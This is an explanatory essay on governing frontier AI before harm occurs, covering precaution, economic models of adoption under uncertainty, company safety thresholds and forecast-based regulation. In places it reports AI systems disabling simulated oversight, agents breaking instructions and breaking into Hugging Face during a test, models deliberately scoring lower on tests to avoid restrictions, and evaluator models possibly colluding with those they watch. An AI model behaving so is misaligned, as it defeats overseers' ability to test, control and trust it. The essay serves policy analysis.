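# Preventing Weaponised and Rogue AI Before Harm Occurs: Safety Protocols, Legal Instruments and Adaptive Governance

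## The dangers, and why waiting for proof is a problem

Proactive governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means putting duties, powers and institutions in place before the harm they guard against occurs. Legislators wrote most safety law after harm had occurred, such as boiler explosions and injuries from medicines. That approach may still be good enough for many uses of AI. The case for acting earlier rests on the dangers that people or states will use AI as a weapon and that AI systems will act outside human control. Some versions of both could kill very many people or be impossible to undo, so a law passed afterwards would be of little use.

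The debate centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training program adjusts using huge quantities of text, images and other data. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand. New abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and the inner workings remain poorly understood, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts. Some laws define the frontier more narrowly than *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), which goes by capability alone and sets no fixed figure for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Its definition also includes agents, which are systems that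 plan and carry out tasks with little human intervention.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of it. The risk of losing control depends heavily on whether and when either arrives, but the risk of attack depends on this less, since a criminal can do a lot of damage with a less capable model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

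### Three dangers

Weaponisation is the use of AI by a person, group or state to cause or prepare serious harm, whether the AI helps plan an attack or operates the weapon. Different kinds of weaponisation need different remedies. When an individual or group uses a model to break into a hospital's computers or work on a pathogen, for example, the developer has usually forbidden that use and the user is usually breaking the law. Safeguards in the model, checks on customers and controls on laboratory materials can all hinder such misuse.

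Military use by states is harder to regulate, because the state buys the AI, uses it and makes the laws that govern it, and much of what it does with AI is lawful. International talks have dealt mostly with autonomous weapon systems, which the Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Hacking on behalf of a government is hard to classify as either crime or war.

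A rogue AI is a system that pursues aims or takes actions its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop. The result is loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues reserve for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In their analysis, this happens only if the system can undermine human control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour, while others consider human extinction plausible.

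The kind of evidence varies by danger. On misuse, Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. Their evidence on biological and chemical weapons was mainly that, in 2025, developers added safeguards before releasing new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. On military use, Raluca Csernatoni writes for Carnegie Europe that AI warfare has come to dominate in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, with barely any oversight. On loss of control, models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory experiments. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also records a growing number of cases in which agents violated their instructions, and in July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI broke into the model-sharing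 platform Hugging Face.

Military use gets the least coverage in the major scientific reviews. The World Internet Conference deliberately excludes it, and Bengio and colleagues give it no chapter. A reader of those documents could easily conclude that only criminals weaponise AI.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers call rules that apply before harm *ex ante* and rules that apply after it *ex post*. Most countries use both. With medicines, an ex ante rule requires a company to run trials and have a regulator approve the results before it may sell a new drug. If the drug injures a patient anyway, an ex post rule lets the patient sue the company for damages.

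Ex post rules don't require anyone to forecast anything, because a court asks who caused an injury after it has occurred. The prospect of paying damages also makes companies careful beforehand. But these rules depend on a victim who is able to sue, a cause that someone can trace and a defendant with enough money, and there might be none of these after a pandemic from an engineered pathogen. Ex ante rules avoid that problem, but the regulator must know what to test for, and patients go without drugs that would have helped them while approval is pending.

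For frontier AI, the controls that apply before harm occurs are still rudimentary. The United Nations panel, a body of 40 scientists and other experts, compares the field with pharmaceuticals and aviation, where independent assessors judge safety against a common standard. AI companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that the companies choose to share. The panel says that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

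### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why waiting until harms are clear in order to write better rules is a problem, and why acting early is an equal one. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

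Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, decades later, cars had become very hard to change. Technologies become entrenched because they grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

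Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not believe better forecasting would solve this problem. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Genus and Stirling highlight his related advice to keep options open, for instance by preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is developing badly by that standard. A small number of private firms with massive computing resources dominate it, and when one of them publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

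Croy identified a problem with Collingridge's remedy of keeping technologies easy to correct. Ease of correction costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge held to be unknowable. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy answers that total ignorance is rare. People considering the electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than their predecessors had in 1908, and most technologies fall in a similar middle ground between ignorance and certainty.

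AI is in the middle ground too, arguably nearer to 1990 than to 1908. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, were already worried about machines escaping control, and developers now know enough about how a model might help an attacker to test for it. The likelihood and timing of the worst outcomes remain unknown. This gap in knowledge is smaller than the one Collingridge described, but still large enough for reasonable people to disagree about whether a given restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

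### The precautionary principle

Environmental policymakers faced this problem earlier and adopted the precautionary principle. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The wording is modest, since it rules out one excuse for delay without prescribing any particular step. It also concerns the environment, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy, although some lawyers claim that precaution is already a duty in international law.

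In 1998, a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, produced a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the Wingspread text no longer requires the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Other versions call for a margin of safety, the best available technology, or a ban until the proponents show that there is no appreciable risk.

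Sunstein accepts the weak reading, which he regards as a truism, though a useful one against industries that demand certainty before anyone regulates them. He objects to the strong reading, under which regulators must act on any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He says this gives no guidance, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. Strict testing of medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean more coal. A tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water can make local water systems so expensive that people dig private wells, where the arsenic may be worse. Under the strong reading, a regulator may neither impose these measures nor refrain from imposing them. He argues that people who think the principle gives guidance are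 usually considering only some of the risks, often the new and unfamiliar ones.

The objection applies to AI almost unchanged. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such abilities. A general rule to be cautious does not settle whether to release such a model, because releasing it helps attackers, while withholding it leaves defenders with flaws they might have fixed.

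Noah Sachs (2011) defends the strong reading in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing in part that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks they create. Sachs and Sunstein disagree less than it seems, because the strong reading fails as a complete account of what a society should do, for the reason Sunstein gives, but is more attractive as a rule about who must produce the evidence. This is particularly true for AI, where developers can examine their systems in ways that outsiders cannot. Even then, as Sunstein remarks of the Wingspread text, everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show. Requiring proof of harmlessness would stop nearly everything, while requiring specified results on specified tests might not.

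Sunstein also suggests applying the weak reading by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the evidence arriving in time.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change fast, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

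The drawbacks of acting early are easy to underrate. For years developers improved models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, so a legislator could reasonably have treated the computing power used in initial training as a proxy for danger. By 2025 the gains came increasingly from refining models after initial training and from using more computing power when they run. A rule tied only to initial training would now miss part of what its drafters wanted to catch, and companies and regulators would already have built their routines around it.

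Waiting has also become dangerous because AI spreads and improves so quickly. The web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. Assessments of AI go out of date quickly too. In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to be very hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 74% with tools when it announced its model Claude Fable 5.2. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Later reports of agents breaking their instructions do not refute that judgement, because an agent can do so without permanently escaping control. But such judgements need updating every few months, and a statute usually takes years to pass.

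The evidence is also less trustworthy than it was for cars. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some have scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment. A clean result may therefore mean either that a model is safe or that the test failed to reveal what it can do, and waiting longer will not necessarily show which is true.

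According to the United Nations (2026) announcement, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said when its report came out that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Taken alone, that argument relies on the strong version of the precautionary principle, and Sunstein's reply applies because nobody can give such a guarantee for coal or antidepressants either. The panel's narrower finding, that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, is a stronger argument. If it is right, proof of danger might arrive only with the damage. The panel still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and it points to harder tests, methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model, and monitoring after release.

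Asking how reversible a harm would be partly solves this problem. The World Internet Conference recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for those that build up slowly. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, fixing thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to roll a system back or shut it down. Waiting for proof is a poor policy for an engineered pandemic, but it is defensible where people can correct the mistake afterwards, which probably covers most of what AI does.

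Few governments have the machinery for this. Of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for, among other things, reporting incidents and near misses. Prevention needs at least these functions:

- a rule for deciding when incomplete evidence is enough to act on, which some researchers have tried to capture in formal models
- detection of dangerous capabilities and of incidents
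- binding duties on those who build and use the systems
- means of stopping a system, a release or a line of development
- someone who pays for harm, and who knows beforehand that they will
- agreement between states, with ways of checking that each keeps to it
- revision of the rules as the technology changes

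## Deciding when to act under uncertainty

A government that cannot wait for proof of danger must decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Economists compare the cost of a restriction with the loss it would prevent on average. This comparison is simple when evidence arrives without anyone using the technology, but much harder when people can only discover the danger by using it.

### A one-year example

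Suppose a government can restrict a new technology for one year. Under the restriction, people forgo a benefit c from using the technology that year. The technology is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous and people use it, then with probability h it causes an irreversible loss L before the year ends. At the end of the year, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody has used it, and the government either lifts the restriction or makes it permanent.

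Allowing use during the year brings an expected loss of p × h × L, so the government should restrict the technology when the cost of restriction, c, is less than p × h × L. If p = 0.1, h = 0.2, L = $500 billion and c = $5 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion, twice the cost of the restriction. The government should then restrict the technology even though it is probably safe and the chance of disaster that year is only 2%. With these values of h, L and c, any p above 5% justifies the restriction, which is far below what a court would accept as proof.

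Irreversibility matters because it makes L large. If people could undo nine-tenths of the damage afterwards at no cost, L would fall to 50 and the expected loss to 1, and a restriction costing 5 would be a mistake. The restriction itself also has to be reversible. If a safe technology stayed banned for another ten years because nobody repealed the rule, the expected cost would be about 50 instead of 5. Economists use the term option value for the advantage of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. A temporary restriction has option value because the government can still allow the technology later, whereas allowing it now could cause a loss that nobody can undo.

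Now suppose that only use reveals the danger. After a year of restriction the government knows no more than before, so p is still 0.1. If it then lifts the restriction, it faces the same expected loss of 10 and has already lost 5 to the restriction, so it would have done better to allow use at once. Restricting for another year would have the same flaw. The choice is therefore between allowing the technology now and never allowing it.

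Over 20 years, ignoring interest, a permanent ban would give up benefits of 90.5. This is 5 in the first year and an average of 4.5 in each later year, because there is a 90% chance that the technology is safe and people would have kept using it. The ban would be worthwhile only if L were above about 4,500, nine times the figure in the example.

A small trial may reduce the risk. If a trial on 5% of the population showed whether the technology was safe, and exposed society to only 5% of the loss, the expected loss would be 0.5. This approach suits medicines, whose side effects occur patient by patient, but is poorly suited to an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control, because a single case could cause the whole loss.

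### When time brings the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same kind of comparison to an entire economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyber attacks, an outcome they call a "disaster". If this happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they continue to cause damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become.

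Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about this simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen, and the number of sectors that have adopted the technology does not affect how fast people learn.

Their rule for each sector has the same form as the one-year rule. A sector should stay with the old technology as long as

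extra output from switching < μ × λ × η × discounted value of the loss

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Here μ corresponds to p in the one-year example, and λ × η to h. Because μ falls with every quiet year and the extra output grows as the technology improves, every sector eventually switches, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The best path is therefore gradual, and typically slow at first and faster later.

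To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. They chose double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts so as to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. On these assumptions, the probability that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years at 2.6% annual improvement and almost 60 at 3.8%.

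A better technology should spread more slowly, but only if the damage it could do would be larger than what it produces. This is because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. When nobody knows how large the damage would be, any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the average damage is small.

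The 40- and 60-year figures are not a serious guide to policy, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. Part of the delay comes from their assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old, so early adopters would take a risk for almost no gain. With their numbers, the rule keeps every sector on the old technology for about 18 years in the 2.6% case and nine in the 3.8% case. The rule would allow earlier adoption of a technology that was already useful on its first day.

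Their finding that firms adopt too quickly depends less on particular numbers. A firm considers only the damage it would bear itself, so it adopts sooner than is best for society. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt. In principle, a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would solve both problems, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. A cruder option is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and make high-damage sectors wait until a fixed date.

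### When only use brings the evidence

However, Gans (2025) finds in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that when people learn about harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, because problems come to light earlier and regulators can respond to them.

The full model, in the 2024 manuscript of Gans's article, has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The probability of harm is μ. The more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice any harm, and full use reveals it for certain. If the planner can withdraw AI once the harm is known, full use in the first period is worthwhile when

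b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the average result in the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second period, multiplied by a discount factor δ because it comes later. Society receives this benefit only if AI has proved harmless.

If b = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.9 and the chance of harm is 30%, society loses 0.5 on average in the first period but gains 0.63 in the second, so it should adopt AI despite the initial expected loss. If society could not learn from adoption, adopting would make sense only if the chance of harm were below 20%. Learning raises this limit to about 32%. (The manuscript's general formula for the limit has a minus sign where the expression above implies a plus, which would make the limit too high.) Delay can backfire because a planner who waits for evidence in this model will never get any.

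Gans compares how fast a planner should adopt AI in the first period with and without the prospect of learning. If adoption is irreversible, the planner must also bear any harm in the second period. An optimist thinks the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and a pessimist thinks the opposite.

| Source of evidence | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
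| Laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The chance to learn leads a pessimist to adopt AI faster, because without it a pessimist would not adopt AI at all. A little use may be worth the risk if it could show that AI is safe, but a planner who is pessimistic enough should still refuse.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and job losses, for which the argument for learning from use is strong. Laboratory tests are informative when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do, but they cannot show how millions of people will change their behaviour. For example, generative AI makes it harder to assess students and may demotivate them, but it could also give them personal tuition, and no test before release would show which effect is larger.

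The argument is much weaker for weapons and loss of control. Developers can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen before they release the model, and the harm would be irreversible. In Gans's table, that combination never favours going faster. However, models increasingly recognise tests, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during one, so even laboratory testing of the most capable systems carries some of the risks of using them.

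### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In practice, people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. At each date, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale it down again. Scaling up produces information, and so does time spent at a given scale, because some side effects may only become visible once many people have used the technology for long enough. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ from the public's because it gains disproportionately if the technology succeeds or does not bear the full harm if it fails.

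Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go any faster. The firm pays no tax or fee as long as it stays within the limit. As results come in, the regulator raises the limit if they are reassuring and leaves it unchanged if they are worrying.

They prove that this rule, the adaptive speed limit, gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests depart from the public's. Each rule has a worst outcome for society, under the least favourable combination of these two unknowns, and no other rule's worst outcome is better than the speed limit's. This is because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and no rule could then do better than the path the regulator would have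 chosen itself. If the firm does know more, it might go more slowly than the limit allows. But the firm is keener to scale up than society is, so anything that makes the firm hold back would be a good enough reason for society to hold back too.

The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would never do better by switching to a different rule partway through. This matters because firms anticipate what regulators will do, and a firm that expects the government to abandon a strict rule may act to bring that about. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed outcome when it knows neither what the firm knows nor what the firm wants. A government can therefore follow the rule without binding itself to it in advance.

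Even with this guarantee, a regulator still has to estimate how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. If those estimates are wrong, the limit will be in the wrong place. The model also has only one firm, so there is no race between developers, and that firm always obeys the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where real limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They also comment on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. With hindsight, they think it was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. A record without significant harm is evidence, and Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on it. But if the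 danger appears only above some level of capability, years without such harm from weaker models are poor evidence about stronger ones.

### Using the time to make AI safer

Delay gives researchers time to make the technology less dangerous, as well as to find out whether it is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule when research can reduce the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how much time this research would need and whether a government could wait that long.

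Gan's government makes two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard rate of a catastrophic loss of control, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet. The second is a development deadline, which limits how late any advance in AI may arrive, so that a rival country does not take the lead.

The scenario comes largely from the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed several ways of slowing frontier AI. It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. The deadline allows a further 12 months, making 30 in total. Whether the government can keep both promises then depends on the following calculation:

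1. Without any safety research, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At this rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 94%.) The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of just under 5%. The hazard is therefore about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research has to reduce the hazard by that factor, which means halving it about 5.8 times.
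3. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. With unrounded figures, the total is 17.2 months.
4. This is within the 30-month limit. But if the research is less productive, it takes proportionately longer, and at 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed productivity it takes the full 30 months.

If the government cannot rule out productivity below 0.57, it cannot guarantee both promises, whatever rule it adopts. Even if it changed the order of the work or paused development, the necessary research would still take too long.

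A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop its models. Training a stronger model is also dangerous in itself. In Gan's scenario this doubles the hazard at the last step, so the company must halve the hazard once more. Gan describes a plan that would work, in which the company does only safety research for 12 months and then follows its original 18-month development path. By this time its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

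This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Customers receive no service for the first 30 months and in total lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. Gan does not establish whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed level.

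Better evidence about safety research would reduce the value lost by keeping the promises. If the government knew that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the company could spend 7.5 months on it before resuming development and serve some customers while it caught up. This would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe would again be about 8%.

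The ceiling alone still allows a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month, sustained for 30 months, gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plan is much safer because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on total risk over the period would control the outcome more directly.

Gan also finds that a pause usually does the most good at the start. The models are still fairly safe then, so waiting adds little risk, and what researchers learn makes every later model safer. Towards the end, running the current model is itself dangerous, and there is less future risk left to reduce. From about month 16, pausing with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good. Starting later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings go out of date. If productivity triples over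 the period and half of the knowledge is lost, Gan finds that the best time to begin a year-long pause is around month 9.

Slowing development can even increase the risk. Gan considers a rule that restricts the computing power available for development, extending the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people run each dangerous model for longer before the period ends.

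### How far to trust the numbers

Gan acknowledges that the inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% probability, the 18 months and the year of permissible delay. Gan chose many of the other figures for illustration, including the amount by which extra computing power speeds up research.

The productivity of safety research is the most doubtful input, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the hazard. Gan derives a figure from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that capping each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. For this calculation, Gan also assumes that the cap is equivalent to a 12-month pause. The requirement that research be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed is therefore relative to a guess, and a regulator could not use it to decide whether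 a real company is safe.

Moderate disagreements about how dangerous the final model would be matter less than disagreements about how well safety research works. If the model were twice as dangerous as Gan assumes, the company would need one extra halving, or about three more months. If safety research were half as productive, the company would need 34 months instead of 17 and would miss the deadline.

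Some estimates of the danger differ widely, however. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Gan finds that lower probabilities leave the 0.57 unchanged, but this is because the model's ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the probability at full speed were 25%, the same arithmetic would require about 3.6 halvings, and a productivity of only 0.35 could be enough.

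The speed of development mainly affects how much value customers lose. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity would fall only slightly, to 0.50. But under the plan that begins with a year of safety research, customers would receive nothing for 48 of the 60 months and so lose 43% of the five-year value.

The percentages are therefore too uncertain to justify any particular ceiling. The reasoning behind them is more useful, because it shows that a government promising to limit both danger and delay is relying on safety research to work fast enough, whether or not it has evidence of this. Gan concludes that the priority is to measure how much safety research reduces the hazard and how well its results carry over to stronger models. That will be difficult because the catastrophe has never happened, so assessors will have to infer its probability from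 what models can do and how they behave in tests.

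## Company safety frameworks and the danger thresholds that trigger them

Frontier developers assess their own models under safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published a safety framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where developers promised to set limits on severe risks.

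Most frameworks rely on thresholds, which are stated levels of capability, training compute or estimated risk at which a duty begins. Companies mainly use capability thresholds, while training compute thresholds appear mostly in laws.

### From a threat to a release decision

Anthropic has one of the more detailed frameworks. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. For chemical and biological weapons of known types, it works roughly like this:

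1. Anthropic names a threat, which here is that a model could help amateurs cause a catastrophe with such a weapon.
2. It sets a threshold. A model reaches it by being able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain the weapon and use it. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background.
3. It tests the model, sometimes with outside evaluators. The policy does not fix in advance which tests settle the question, because Anthropic thinks AI is changing too fast for that.
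4. It applies safeguards. These include programs that detect and block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model's weights.
5. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it.

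OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow similar steps but word their thresholds differently. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cyber attacks if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by attacking reasonably well-defended targets without human help. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what attackers could get without AI.

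*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these frameworks and points out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It had put off setting one, and in February 2026 it dropped the category, though it still runs cyber tests. The gap is strange because an Anthropic model scored highest on the cyber test that the paper relies on most.

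### Capability, risk and forecasts

A capability trigger like OpenAI's is met when a model can perform a specified task. Outsiders can repeat the test, and nobody has to agree on how likely an attack is. But danger also depends on who can use the model and what defences they would face, and the test can identify a capability only after the model has it.

A risk trigger takes effect when the estimated probability and severity of harm together pass a limit. This is closer to what a government cares about, and it lets a company offer a capable model to a few vetted customers but not to everyone. However, the risk is difficult to estimate. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a member of the public who objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Companies can also use a rough risk estimate to decide where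 to set a capability threshold.

Forecasts can warn of a dangerous capability before it exists. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), by the economist Jason Abaluck, sets out the most developed scheme of this kind. A government agency, or a body under contract to one, would run several AI systems as evaluators, with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. If the combined estimate passed a limit, frontier development would stop during a human audit. It could restart once the forecast danger of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

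The questions would have to be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The evaluators must estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 contributing substantially to the incident.

According to Abaluck's analysis, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than superforecasters, people with a proven forecasting record. He would therefore use superforecasters alongside the models until the models catch up. He would first test the evaluators on more common events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents.

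Those tests would catch a bad forecaster, but they couldn't show whether an evaluator can tell a small chance of catastrophe from a tiny one. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and an evaluator puts it at 1%. This tenfold error worsens its expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, which is too little for any realistic track record to reveal. In Abaluck's data, the gap between the scores of two ordinary models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is 0.015, nearly 200 times as large.

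The rule for resuming development also depends on the forecast risk falling during the pause. It should fall if the company does useful safety work. But if the only way to find out whether the model is dangerous is to use it, the forecast may never fall, and the pause would be permanent.

Abaluck does not set a fixed limit. He says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would plainly call for action, but a much smaller risk might justify a shutdown. Because an evaluator built on one company's model would be reading a rival's code, he would run it in a sealed environment. It would release only probabilities and share its reasons only with the regulator. Evaluators might also collude with the models they watch, so he would draw them from several developers and conceal which ones are in use, though he doesn't claim that this removes the risk. A company that hid information could lose its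 permission to train frontier models.

### Common levels for every company

When each company writes its own thresholds, the company with the weakest thresholds can release its models sooner and put pressure on the rest. Anterola and colleagues therefore look for a minimum that would apply to every company but let any company be stricter.

For deliberate misuse they start from expected harm. For each type of attack,

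expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model and add up the differences across all attack types. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

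Whether a model is acceptable can depend on how the company releases it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total harm of $100 million a year. If a public model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. If the company instead limits the model to vetted customers, and this cuts exposure to a tenth, the model adds $8 million.

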